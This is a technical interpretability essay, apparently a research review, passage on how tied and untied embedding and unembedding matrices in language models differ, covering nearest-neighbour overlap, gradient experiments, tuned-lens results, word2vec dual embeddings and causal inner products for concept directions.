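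#### How well the claim holds up

For OLMo and Qwen3, the claim still holds after these corrections, because neighbour overlap supports it without any fitted map. The tied OLMo matrix shares 73% of its neighbours with the untied output matrix and 50% with the untied input matrix. In Qwen3, the figures are 71% and 37%. The untied Qwen3 input matrix also has the same overlap, 36.6%, with its own model's output matrix as with the other model's tied matrix, which supports the claim just as strongly. The two corresponding overlaps in OLMo are similar.

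The Pythia comparison is much weaker evidence. Pythia's untied input and output matrices overlap more with each other (0.611) than either does with GPT-Neo's tied matrix (0.408 and 0.372). By this measure, belonging to the same model matters more than having the same role, since Pythia's output matrix is more like its own model's input matrix than like GPT-Neo's tied matrix. The rotation score gives the opposite order for these two comparisons, but by a small margin (0.507 against 0.456). Lopardo and colleagues suggest that the effect is weaker because the two models differ more, which is plausible but untested.

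None of the three comparisons includes a baseline for how much two output matrices from separate untied runs would overlap. If that baseline were also around 0.73 for OLMo, a tied matrix would be practically an output matrix, whereas a baseline of 0.9 would mean the input role still had a visible influence. Some of the overlap in every comparison probably comes from spelling variants. Shravan looked up words such as "run" in the input matrices of six recent models, both tied and untied, and found the nearest-token lists full of the same word with a capital letter, a leading space or punctuation.

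### Changing the gradient balance

Lopardo and colleagues attribute the resemblance to the output side supplying roughly 70% of the gradient early in training. They compared the norms (overall lengths) of the two gradients across the whole matrix over the first 1,000 steps. To test whether that balance shapes the matrix, they trained tied OLMo-1B models with the input gradient multiplied by a constant, then aligned each resulting matrix with the embedding and unembedding matrices of the untied July model at the same step.

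| Step | Input gradient | Cosine with untied input | Cosine with untied output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | unchanged | 0.172 | 0.197 |
| 1,000 | × 2 | 0.173 | 0.197 |
| 1,000 | × 10 | 0.173 | 0.190 |
| 10,000 | unchanged | 0.216 | 0.384 |
| 10,000 | × 5 | 0.222 | 0.369 |

Given the chance level of 0.17, the tied matrix at step 1,000 has no detectable relation to the untied input matrix, with or without scaling, and has only just begun to resemble the output matrix. A change from 0.172 to 0.173 doesn't support Lopardo and colleagues' description of the early changes as already in the correct direction. The tenfold scaling did slightly lower the match with the output matrix.

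By step 10,000, the fivefold scaling had moved both scores in the predicted direction, by 0.006 and 0.015. With one run per setting, it is hard to tell whether effects this small would recur with a new random seed. Even if they are real, they are surprisingly small. If the input side supplies 30% of the combined norm, a fivefold increase should raise its share to about 68%, provided the raw gradients stay the same. But the shared matrix remained much closer to the untied output matrix than to the untied input matrix. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the gradient balance has a causal effect, but it is evidence against the paper's stronger claim that the balance determines which role dominates.

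One possible reason is that frequent tokens contribute most of the input gradient's norm, whereas the average cosine counts every token in the vocabulary equally. A rare token's input gradient is zero at most steps, so multiplying it by five has no effect at those steps.

The scaled model's perplexity on WikiText-2, where lower is better, rose from 35.71 to 36.64, and its scores on eight other benchmarks were mixed. Lopardo and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off inherent in tying, because improving a row for one role makes it worse for the other.

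### The early layers

If a shared matrix mainly suits the output, the first layers of a tied model have to work with vectors made for another purpose. Lopardo and colleagues looked for a cost with the tuned lens, which trains a separate affine map (a matrix $A_\ell$ plus a constant vector $b_\ell$) for each layer before applying the logit lens:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

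Training the lens minimizes the KL divergence between its probabilities and the full model's final probabilities. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical.

The tied model had the higher divergence at the input layer in all three pairs. It was about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo-1B, compared with 7.0 in the untied one; 17 in GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with 7 in Pythia-2.8B; and 25 in Qwen3-4B, compared with 12 in Qwen3-8B. In the last two pairs, the two models' divergences converged around layer 10.

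The two largest of these values are suspicious. A lens that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most $\log_2 V$, if the divergence is measured in the usual direction, from the model's final distribution to the lens's. That limit is about 15.6 bits for GPT-Neo's vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 17.2 bits for Qwen3's 150,000. The trained lenses for these tied models therefore did worse than a uniform guess. Lopardo and colleagues trained every lens for the same number of steps, which was evidently too few for the tied models. The gaps of 10 and 13 bits may reflect how hard the maps were to train more than what the layers contain.

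The 2-bit gap in OLMo does not have this problem and is the best evidence of a drawback. But at the input layer, the hidden state is only the current token's row, so the lens has to predict the next token from that row. A higher divergence there means that a linear map recovers less information about the next token from the row. Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that later layers may make up for this.

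### Similarity within each matrix

*Representational Capacity* makes a broader comparison across 45 open models. For each input matrix, it computes $\varepsilon = \mu + 2\sigma$, the mean plus two standard deviations of the cosines between all pairs of rows. The paper uses $\varepsilon$ as a rough boundary between accidental similarity and real relationships. A low $\varepsilon$ means most pairs of token vectors are nearly orthogonal.

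The models fall into two groups. Fourteen have values above 0.2, and the other 31 have values just under 0.1 or lower. Random vectors would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, so their $\varepsilon$ would be $2/\sqrt{d}$. The last column lists this value for comparison.

| Model | Matrices | Width | ε | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | tied | 2,048 | 0.282 | 0.044 |
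| Llama 3.1 8B | untied | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 |
| Qwen3-4B | tied | 2,560 | 0.208 | 0.040 |
| Qwen3-8B | untied | 4,096 | 0.060 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | untied | 7,168 | 0.059 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 7B | tied | 3,072 | 0.999 | 0.036 |
| Gemma 2 9B | tied | 3,584 | 0.398 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 2 27B | tied | 4,608 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Gemma 3 27B | tied | 5,376 | 0.074 | 0.027 |
| gpt-oss-20b | untied | 2,880 | 0.281 | 0.037 |
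| gpt-oss-120b | untied | 2,880 | 0.230 | 0.037 |

Nearly all of the high values belong to tied models. The paper also finds that the similarities in a tied matrix follow the pattern of an untied output matrix, which agrees with what Lopardo and colleagues found using a different method. It suggests that serving both roles makes a matrix's rows less likely to be nearly orthogonal. The output role alone could also cause this by shifting the mean row.

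Tying alone does not determine similarity. The paper names Gemma as a tied family with some low values, and the table shows that these belong to its larger models. Gemma 2 has high similarity at 9 billion parameters and low similarity at 27 billion, although each version uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. In the other direction, both gpt-oss models have high similarity, even though the census by Liu and colleagues lists gpt-oss-120b as untied. Shravan describes that model as tied. Tied models also tend to be small, so the effect of tying is hard to separate from the effect of size. Nobody has trained the same model with and without tying and compared $\varepsilon$.

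Gemma 7B is an outlier with a value of 0.999, which means almost any two of its tokens have a cosine near 1. *Representational Capacity* does not investigate the cause.

Ethayarajh (2019), as Shravan recounts, found anisotropy throughout the layers of BERT and GPT-2. Both models tie their matrices. Machina and Mercer argued in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* (2024) that the architecture does not make anisotropy inevitable. According to Lopardo and colleagues, Machina and Mercer found less of it in the untied Pythia models than in tied ones. But Pythia differs from the tied models in more than tying, so this comparison can't isolate the cause either.

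### How tied models recover word order

Tied models such as GPT-2 work well even though one matrix has to serve as both input embedding and unembedding. This may be partly because the two roles overlap. Bertolotti and Cazzola found in *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis* that words with similar meanings have similar input rows, while words that appear in similar contexts have similar output rows. One row can serve both roles to the extent that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Word order is harder to handle, because the dot product of two rows from the same matrix is the same whichever word comes first.

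In a model with no layers or normalisation, the softmax leaves some room for asymmetry, because it divides by a different total for each current token. With shared rows, the probability of $v$ after $s$ is

$$P(v \mid s) = \frac{e^{\,e_s \cdot e_v}}{Z_s}, \qquad Z_s = \sum_u e^{\,e_s \cdot e_u}$$

so "York" can be likelier after "New" than "New" is after "York". But multiplying both sides by $Z_s$ shows that

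$$Z_s\,P(v \mid s) = Z_v\,P(s \mid v)$$

If such a model generated a long text, each token $s$ would appear with a frequency proportional to $Z_s$. The equation then means that every pair of neighbouring tokens would be equally common in either order. In English, however, "of the" is one of the most common pairs, while "the of" hardly ever occurs.

Adding layers leaves this direct path from the shared matrix to its own transpose in place, because the token's original row stays in the residual stream. Write $\Delta$ for everything the blocks have added at that position and $r$ for the typical size of a coordinate in the final hidden state. With RMSNorm, the logit of token $v$ is then

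$$z_v = \frac{1}{r}\Big[\,e_v \cdot (w \odot e_s) + e_v \cdot (w \odot \Delta)\Big]$$

The first term inside the brackets is still symmetric in $s$ and $v$, since the gains $w$ only reweight the coordinates. It is usually largest when $v = s$, which favours repeating the current token. The second term has to account for word order and outweigh this unwanted bias towards repetition.

In GPT-2, this tendency is strong when nothing counteracts it. Arora reported in a forum discussion that multiplying a row of GPT-2's embedding matrix directly by the transposed matrix ranks that row's own token first in nearly every case. In GPT-Neo, the same test always returns the token whose row has the largest norm, because all the rows share a large constant offset.

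A matrix $A$ between the lookup and the scoring can break the symmetry, because the score becomes $e_v \cdot A e_s$, which generally differs from $e_s \cdot A e_v$. The first block can apply such a transformation, with the added flexibility of a nonlinear layer, and there is good evidence that GPT-2's first block does.

### A second embedding in GPT-2

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied a single attention head in GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. To describe what the head reads, they represented each token in the context by the output of the first feed-forward layer, MLP0, rather than by the token's row in the shared matrix. They switched off the attention layer before MLP0 so that no other token could influence this output, which they call the effective embedding. Like a matrix, it gives one vector per vocabulary token, but the model computes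 these vectors instead of storing them.

They justified this with a deletion test on GPT-2 Small, using 3,000 documents. They subtracted the original embedding from the residual stream immediately after MLP0 had added its output, which removed it from the input to all later layers and the final prediction. The average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so GPT-2 Small no longer depends on the original embedding after that point. Earlier studies of the same model had also found that MLP0's output often mattered more than the embedding where later layers used the token's identity.

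This fits nostalgebraist's observation that GPT-2's hidden states no longer look much like the input token after one layer. They still encode the token's identity, but in the form of MLP0's output.

The attention head's behaviour is further evidence that GPT-2 keeps two representations of each token. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head finds the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour "love" again, and the head suppresses it, making "war" more likely. The head must therefore match the representation of a token as a prediction with the representation of the same token as an input.

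McDougall and colleagues checked this match in the weights. They represented the predicted token by its row in the shared matrix and the earlier input token by its effective embedding, then computed the head's attention score for every pair of tokens. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the predicted token scored highest with its own effective embedding. The match was much weaker when they used effective embeddings for both tokens. The head therefore depends on a difference between a token's row and its effective embedding, even though the model stores only one row for each token.

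By layer 10, the effective embedding is only an approximation. In cases where the head mattered most, McDougall and colleagues projected its input from the most important earlier tokens onto those tokens' effective embeddings. Attention to these tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. With a fuller version, which passed each token through all the preceding layers with almost no information from its context, the drop was 0.06.

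They also speculate about whether heads like this one form because of tying, to cancel the direct path's bias toward repeating the current token. The strongest examples they found were in GPT-2 Small and other tied models, but similar heads exist in untied models, which lack this bias.

Tying may not be the main reason for MLP0's role either. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, found small parts of trained models of up to a billion parameters that predict the next token from the current one alone. Removing these parts seriously damages the models. Every model has to get from the current token to a prediction of the next, and an untied model's layers also help do this. The symmetry argument shows only that a tied model must use its layers for it.

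### Looking up a direction in a tied matrix

In a tied model, the embedding lens and the logit lens use the same rows, and those rows mostly have the geometry of an output matrix. The nearest-token lists from both lenses are therefore better suited to showing what a direction would predict than what the model has read. Switching lenses still changes the normalisation and the score, but it doesn't provide independent evidence from a second matrix.

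A tied lookup also doesn't distinguish between a token's two roles. If "plasma" tops the list, the direction may represent "plasma" as the current token or as the next one. A hidden state's position in the text sometimes shows which, since a state at the word "plasma" is more likely to represent the current token, and a state just before it the next one. This check isn't available for a probe or a steering vector, which has no position in a text.

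Unrelated nearest tokens don't show that the model has lost information about a word. If the hidden state at "plasma" in layer 3 of GPT-2 Small has neighbours unrelated to the word, later layers may still have full access to information about it through MLP0's output, which need not resemble the embedding row for "plasma".

Effective embeddings can help check both cases. A researcher can compute them for the whole vocabulary with a single pass through the first block, then use them as a second set of reference vectors. A direction close to the effective embedding of "plasma" probably marks the word as input, while one close to its row in the shared matrix probably promotes it as output. McDougall and colleagues established this second set only for GPT-2 Small, so a researcher studying another tied model should run the deletion test first. If the loss rises sharply when the original rows are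 removed after the first block, later layers still rely on them, and MLP0's output can't replace the input embedding.

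## What kind of similarity each matrix records

In the untied models that Lopardo and colleagues compared, a token shared only 37% to 61% of its ten nearest neighbours between W_E and W_U, partly because closeness means something different in each matrix. According to Press and Wolf, two words should have similar input rows when the network ought to react to them in the same way, as with synonyms, and similar output rows when they are interchangeable and so deserve similar scores. The input criterion therefore depends on the text that follows a token, and the output criterion on the text that precedes it.

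### What makes two rows close

For output rows, the softmax gives an exact condition. Dividing the probabilities of tokens $a$ and $b$ cancels the sum over the vocabulary:

$$\log \frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = (u_a - u_b)\cdot h$$

If tokens $a$ and $b$ are equally likely in every context, the difference between their rows in $W_U$ has a dot product of zero with every final hidden state $h$, taken after normalisation. When the hidden states point in enough different directions, this is possible only if the rows are identical. If $a$ is always four times as likely as $b$, the rows can differ only along a direction in which all hidden states have the same component. Tokens that a model predicts in the same contexts therefore end up close in $W_U$, whatever the rest of the network does.

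Input rows have no such equation. Two nearly identical input rows lead to nearly identical predictions, unless the layers amplify the small difference. But the layers can also turn two distant rows into the same result. Closeness in W_E is therefore good evidence that a model treats two tokens alike, while distance is only weak evidence that it treats them differently.

The articles "a" and "an" meet the output condition much better than the input condition. After "She bought", either could come next, depending on a noun that hasn't appeared yet. Both are likely after the same verbs and prepositions, so their output rows should be close. They shouldn't be identical, because after "It was raining, so she opened" the likely noun is "umbrella", and the model should favour "an". As inputs, the two articles are followed by almost entirely different tokens, so their input rows must differ enough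 for the layers to tell them apart. The input rows may still have much in common, since both articles begin a noun phrase. These expectations follow from the training objective, not from measured cosines in any model.

Schütze, in *Distributional Part-of-Speech Tagging*, used the same pair to illustrate a problem with word counts. The paper represents each word by two vectors, one counting the words directly to its left and the other those directly to its right. "A" and "an" have no right neighbours in common. Schütze treated this as a quirk of pronunciation and removed it by compressing the vectors to 50 dimensions. A language model can't ignore the quirk, because its loss would rise at every article. Even after compression, the left and right vectors give different neighbours:

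| Word | Similar words to the left | Similar words to the right |
|---|---|---|
| onto | into, toward, away, off, together | reduce, among, regarding, against, towards |
| seemed | appeared, might, would, remained, had | seem, seems, wanted, want, going |

The middle column corresponds roughly to similarity in W_U and the last column to similarity in W_E. "Likely" is also among the right-hand neighbours of "seemed", because an infinitive with "to" can follow both, although the two words rarely fit the same gap in a sentence. The comparison with a language model is loose because both of the model's matrices depend on much more of the text than one adjacent word.

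### The two vectors of word2vec

Word2vec also learns two vectors per word, but has no layers between them. Its continuous bag-of-words version predicts a word from the words on both sides of it. It averages the input vectors (IN) of those words and takes the dot product of that average with the output vector (OUT) of each candidate. By default, the software discards the OUT vectors after training.

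Nalisnick, Mitra and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Document Ranking with Dual Word Embeddings*, kept both sets to rank search results. They trained the vectors on about 619 million Bing queries and found that a word's neighbours depend on which sets one compares. Mitra, Nalisnick and colleagues (2016), in *A Dual Embedding Space Model for Document Ranking*, the extended version of that work, list the nearest neighbours of "yale" by cosine. "Yale" itself comes first in all three lists, followed by:

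| IN to IN | OUT to OUT | IN to OUT |
|---|---|---|
| harvard | uconn | faculty |
| nyu | harvard | alumni |
| cornell | tulane | orientation |
| tulane | nyu | haven |
| tufts | tufts | graduate |

The first two columns contain other universities, which Mitra and colleagues call typical similarity. The third contains words that people type alongside "yale", which they call topical similarity. Training moves a word's IN vector towards the OUT vectors of the words that occur with it. "Yale" and "harvard" both occur with "faculty" and "alumni", so their IN vectors move towards the same OUT vectors and end up close to each other.

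These lists are chosen examples, but the difference also affected search quality. Nalisnick and colleagues ranked documents for 7,741 queries and scored the rankings with NDCG@10, which measures how well the ten highest-ranked documents match human judgements of relevance. IN-to-OUT similarity scored 47.89, IN-to-IN similarity scored 46.36, and BM25, a standard method based on word counts, scored 44.77. This makes sense because the word "faculty" in a document is better evidence than "harvard" that the document is about Yale.

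The IN-to-IN and OUT-to-OUT lists share four of their five universities, but the two matrices agree less in language models. Word2vec uses context on both sides of a word, so whenever one word helps to predict a second, the second also helps to predict the first. Both vectors of a word therefore reflect the same pairings. A language model lacks this symmetry because it predicts each word only from the words before it. Press and Wolf found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the word-pair cosines of word2vec's two matrices, but only 0.13 and 0.16 in two untied recurrent language models.

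The IN-to-OUT comparison doesn't carry over directly to transformers either. Word2vec trains the dot products between IN and OUT vectors, whereas a transformer has many layers between W_E and W_U, and a token's rows in the two matrices are nearly orthogonal. The closest counterpart is the logit lens, which compares W_U rows with a hidden state instead of averaged IN vectors. A hidden state in a passage about Yale can therefore produce a list of topically related tokens, such as "faculty" and "alumni", even if the nearest rows to the W_U row for "Yale" are other universities.

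### Human ratings of similarity

Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, examined both matrices of two untied models, Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B. They compared the distances between rows with human ratings of word pairs. In Pythia's final input matrix, W_E, the correlation was 0.56 with ratings of similarity, as between "car" and "truck", but only 0.21 with ratings of relatedness, as between "car" and "road". For GloVe, an older method for learning word vectors, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.50. Distances in Pythia's W_E therefore reflect whether words are of the same type more than whether they share a topic, and the difference is larger than in GloVe.

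The output matrices matched human ratings about as well as the input matrices did, but a model's two matrices correlated fairly weakly with each other. These results are compatible because the ratings cover only a few hundred pairs of mostly common words. Two matrices can both place "car" closer to "truck" than to "road" and still differ in most of their other neighbours. Papadimitriou and Prince also found that the input and output matrices agreed more for frequent words than for rare ones.

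The input matrix may need more training text to reach this point. Press and Wolf trained a small recurrent network on text8, a short sample of Wikipedia. Its input matrix scored 0.26 on one benchmark of human ratings, and its output matrix scored 0.50. The gap is consistent with input rows receiving fewer updates, although the network also differed from Pythia in design and size.

Other influences on W_E have little to do with meaning. In Pythia, words of similar frequency rank moved closer together throughout training. When Papadimitriou and Prince divided the 1,000 most frequent words into groups of 100, only the top group lost all trace of its random starting arrangement. Most tokens are far rarer than these words, so some of the neighbours in a W_E list may be left over from initialisation.

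### Spelling variants

Shravan found that spelling variants fill many of the nearest-token lists in the input matrices of six models. Shravan took the five nearest tokens to each of 20 strings, using cosine similarity after subtracting the mean row, and calculated the share that differ from the original string, ignoring spaces, punctuation and capitalization. This share is close to 1 in a random matrix, but averaged 0.54 in the trained ones.

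Even that average understates the pattern, because two of the four word families in the test contain strings that span several tokens, which distorts the search. The other two families averaged 0.32, so about two thirds of the neighbours were variants of the original word. For "run", the lists for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.2 1B contained only variants, leaving out "runs", "running" and "runner".

Inflected forms are close together in other cases. In Pythia's input matrix, the pairs whose distance fell most after step 20,000 were rare technical nouns and their plurals. A rare noun probably has few spelling variants in the vocabulary, so its plural can be its nearest neighbour, whereas "run" has enough variants to take up its five nearest neighbours.

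The input criterion explains these lists well. "Run" and "run" carry almost the same information about the text that follows. But the model should predict them in different contexts. The capitalised form usually starts a sentence or title, the form with a leading space follows another word, and the form without one may follow a bracket or an underscore in code. Variants should therefore be less dominant in W_U than in W_E.

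The evidence for this second prediction is incomplete, because Shravan didn't search the separate output matrices of the untied models. The tied models offer a partial check, since their matrices mostly have output geometry, and they don't support a large difference:

| Model | Matrices | Share of neighbours that are not variants |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | tied | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | tied | 0.46 |
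| Qwen3-32B | untied | 0.54 |
| SmolLM2-135M | tied | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | untied | 0.65 |

Two of the three tied models have more variants among their neighbours than either untied model. One possible explanation is that the final hidden state represents the next word and its form separately. The output rows for "Run" and "run" would then share a large component for the word and differ in a smaller one for the form. With so few models and strings, vocabulary or training data may also explain the differences in scores.

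A longer list usually includes tokens other than variants of the word. Shravan trained a tied model of GPT-2's smallest size on 2.5 billion tokens. In that model, the ten nearest tokens to "nation" were, in order, two variants of the word, "world", "population", the fragments "itution", "ation" and "avage", and then "regime", "establishment" and "child". Several of these are related to "nation" in meaning, but "itution" and "ation" share only its ending.

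### Weaker conceptual similarities

Conceptual information is easier to find by comparing many words along one direction than by looking up the neighbours of a single word. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) built 28 such directions in the embedding matrix, each from ten pairs of opposites such as "kind" and "cruel". For each pair, they subtracted one word's row from the other's and scaled the difference to length one. They then averaged the results. Subtraction removes whatever the two rows have in common, including any shift shared by every row of the matrix.

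They then took the cosine between each direction and the rows for 301 words, and compared the results with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people. The correlations ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. Three main components explained 40% to 55% of the variation across the 28 scales; they would have explained about 11% if the scales had been unrelated. The first component ran from bad to good, the second from bland to vibrant, and the third roughly from calm to active.

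The main results come from the Gemma 3 models, which use the same matrix for input and output, so these results don't show what a separate W_E contains. Kozlowski and colleagues found similar but somewhat weaker patterns in other models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which has a separate input matrix. An input matrix can therefore contain such directions without also serving as the unembedding.

A further experiment gives evidence about the input role even in the tied models. Kozlowski and colleagues moved a word's row along one direction and asked the model to choose between two opposites on another scale. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful", for example, also made the model more likely to associate it with kindness. They divided the probability of one opposite by the sum of the probabilities of both. Changing the output row for "winter" can't affect this ratio, because that row sets only the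 score of "winter" itself, so the effect must come from the layers' response to the changed input.

### What a sensible list looks like

When the nearest tokens in W_E are spelling variants of one word, the direction usually lies close to that word as an input. The variants are not evidence of a broader concept, and five variants of "run" should count as one label. A researcher can merge them and extend the list until it contains five or ten different words. If those words are of the same type, such as "truck", "van" and "bus", the direction may represent a category. If they have nothing in common, the label should remain the single word.

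A random direction would very rarely produce a list of nearest tokens made up entirely of spelling variants, so such a list is unlikely to be noise. Shravan found a cosine of about 0.5 between variants such as "run" and "RUN". In a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, the top token for a random direction scores roughly 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. A variant of that token would on average score only about half as high, and would reach the top five in roughly 2% of cases. This estimate assumes that rows have equal length and are otherwise unrelated.

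The tokens nearest a conceptual direction can be less clearly related to the concept than the semantic axes suggest. Kozlowski and colleagues ranked 301 ordinary single-token words, whereas a search of the full vocabulary also includes word fragments, names and pieces of code. On a direction for kindness, "gentle" might score well above "brutal" even though unrelated tokens top the list. Comparing the scores of chosen words is therefore a better test of such a direction than reading its five nearest tokens.

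In W_U, a sensible list contains tokens that could fill the same position in a text. These tokens often share a grammatical role, a leading space or a capital letter. They can also be word fragments that look meaningless alone, such as "oreceptor" and "oregressive" in nostalgebraist's example, which can both complete "aut". When a W_U list mixes forms that rarely fit the same position, such as "Run" and "run", the direction probably promotes the word without determining its form. For a hidden state, a list of different words on one topic can also be sensible, since the model may assign these words high probability in the passage. Hubs, which are tokens that appear in the lists of many unrelated directions, are uninformative in either matrix.

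## Why a direction can have sensible neighbours in one matrix and noise in the other

A direction near the input row for "truck" should return vehicles from W_E. In an untied model, the same direction will often return unrelated tokens from W_U. The direction can still be meaningful, because the unrelated tokens can have at least three causes. The two matrices may encode the same similarities along different axes. The direction may change a concept without being the one that separates the concept's tokens. Or it may have almost no effect on any token's logit, so no row of W_U could be used to label it.

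### The same similarities along different axes

Three tokens in two dimensions are enough to show the effect of different axes. The last two columns give the dot product of each row with the direction (1, 0).

| Token | Row in W_E | Row in W_U | Score in W_E | Score in W_U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| dog | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| car | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | −0.6 | 0.8 |

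Every row has length one, so cosines and dot products agree. The rows of W_U are the rows of W_E rotated 90 degrees clockwise, so the cosines between tokens are the same in both matrices, at 0.8 for "cat" and "dog", 0 for "dog" and "car", and −0.6 for "cat" and "car". But the tokens nearest to the direction (1, 0), in order, are cat, dog, car in W_E and car, dog, cat in W_U. If the direction is also rotated 90 degrees clockwise, to (0, −1), the order in W_U becomes cat, dog, car.

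Each token's input row in this two-dimensional example is at a right angle to its output row, so the same-token cosine is zero even though the similarities between tokens are the same in both matrices. Lopardo and colleagues measured average same-token cosines almost as low in real untied models. Using the wrong matrix reversed the list of neighbours in the example. In 2,048 dimensions, a direction near the input row for "cat" is nearly at a right angle to most output rows, so small accidental cosines decide the order and the list looks random.

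Looking up an input row in W_U is a likely exception. It may return tokens that often come next, because part of the training signal moves the input row for "New", for example, towards the output row for "York". These neighbours would be meaningful, but they would describe what follows the token rather than the token itself.

#### Why the comparison has to stay within one model

Lopardo and colleagues also found same-token cosines near zero between separately trained models, but that result doesn't help answer this question. The models start from different random values, so their axes have no fixed relation, and the cosines would be near zero even if both models had learned identical similarities between tokens.

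In a model with RMSNorm, once the gains are absorbed into the neighbouring weights, rotating all the rows of W_E and W_U together and adjusting the layers to match leaves every prediction unchanged. This works because RMSNorm's scaling factor depends only on a vector's length, which a rotation preserves. The rotation changes the cosines between this model's vectors and any other model's, but not those between its own W_E and W_U. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) generalises this kind of check. If a parameter change preserves the model's function but alters a measured quantity, that quantity is a property of the parameters and not of the function.

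Within one model, the dot product of a token's input embedding and unembedding rows is also the input row's direct contribution to that token's logit, apart from the final normalisation.

#### Why the shared stream doesn't align the axes

The residual stream connects W_E to W_U, but the layers can move information from one set of axes to the other. In the example, a single linear layer can do this by adding $(y - x,\ -x - y)$ to each vector $(x, y)$. It adds (−1, −1) to the input row for "cat", (1, 0), which gives its output row, (0, −1). The same layer also converts the input rows for "dog" and "car" to their output rows.

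Real models need such a conversion when they predict a word that appeared earlier, as with the second "plasma" in nostalgebraist's test sentence. An attention head can read along the word's input axes at the earlier position and write along the word's output axes at the later one. *Representational Capacity* describes the weight vectors in each block as probes that measure how far the stream points in some direction. A block need not write its result along the direction it read.

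Aligned axes would give an untied model the bias towards repetition that tied models have to overcome. But the rows start out random and therefore nearly at right angles, so a near-zero cosine isn't evidence that training pushed them apart. The simplest explanation is that there was little pressure during training to align them.

A single rotation also describes real models much less well than the example. Even the best rotation only partly aligns OLMo-1B's input embedding and unembedding matrices, so rotating a direction to fit the other matrix recovers at most part of the direction's list of nearest tokens.

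### Changing a concept and separating its tokens

A direction can also give a poor list because of how a researcher obtained it, and this can happen in tied models too. For example, a researcher can build a direction for grammatical or natural gender by subtracting the output row for "king" from the output row for "queen", or by subtracting the final hidden state of "He is the monarch of England," from that of "She is the monarch of England,". The two directions generally differ. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows how to convert one into the other.

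In their paper, the "embedding" of a text is its final hidden state after normalisation, not a row of W_E. The "unembedding" of a word is its row in W_U, as usual. Their proof that embedding and unembedding representations can coincide therefore compares final hidden states with W_U and does not involve W_E.

#### Two conditions on a direction

Park and colleagues define a concept through pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be changed from English to both French and Russian at once.

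Let $\gamma_W$ be the direction shared by the output-row differences for concept W. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are $(u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}) \cdot h$, so $\gamma_W$ measures the concept in a hidden state. A direction $\lambda_W$ that changes the concept and leaves the others alone has to satisfy

$$\lambda_W \cdot \gamma_W > 0, \qquad \lambda_W \cdot \gamma_Z = 0$$

for every concept Z that is separable from W. The measuring direction $\gamma_W$ always meets the first condition, but it meets the second only if it happens to be at a right angle to every $\gamma_Z$.

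In this made-up case, the gender difference is (2, 0) in both languages and the language difference is (1, 1) for both genders, so the two concepts are not at right angles.

| Token | Row in W_U | Score against (1, 0) | Score against (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| queen | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| roi | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| reine | (3, 1) | 3 | 2 |

Adding the measuring direction (1, 0) to a hidden state raises the female words by 2 logits relative to the male ones, but it also raises the French words by 1 relative to the English ones. Adding (1, −1) has the same effect on gender and none on language. The measuring direction's list therefore starts with "reine", which is both female and French, while the list for (1, −1) ranks the two female words equally.

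The direction used to change gender is a poor measure of it. Suppose a hidden state moves by (0, 1), which favours French by 1 logit and doesn't change the odds of "queen" against "king". Its dot product with (1, −1) still falls by 1, which would wrongly suggest a change of gender.

#### The covariance that links them

A model has far too many concepts for anyone to check every $\gamma_Z$. Park and colleagues instead assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated in a word picked uniformly at random from the vocabulary. For example, knowing that the word is French barely helps predict whether it refers to a man or a woman.

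In simplified form, the argument writes each output row as the mean row plus an amount $s_k$ of each concept direction $\gamma_k$. If the amounts are uncorrelated, the covariance matrix of the rows is

$$\Sigma = \sum_k \text{Var}(s_k)\, \gamma_k \gamma_k^\top$$

When the concept directions form a basis of the space, $\gamma_Z^\top \Sigma^{-1} \gamma_W = 0$ for any two different concepts. The direction

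$$\lambda_W = \Sigma^{-1} \gamma_W$$

therefore satisfies both conditions. For the four words in the table, the calculation is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

which points along (1, −1), as it should. Park and colleagues call $\langle a, b\rangle_C = a^\top \Sigma^{-1} b$ a causal inner product. It replaces the ordinary dot product when one compares two output-row differences, and separable concepts are then at right angles. Their theory leaves one free number per dimension in the choice of this product. They set all of them to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for doing so.

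#### Why training doesn't settle the angles

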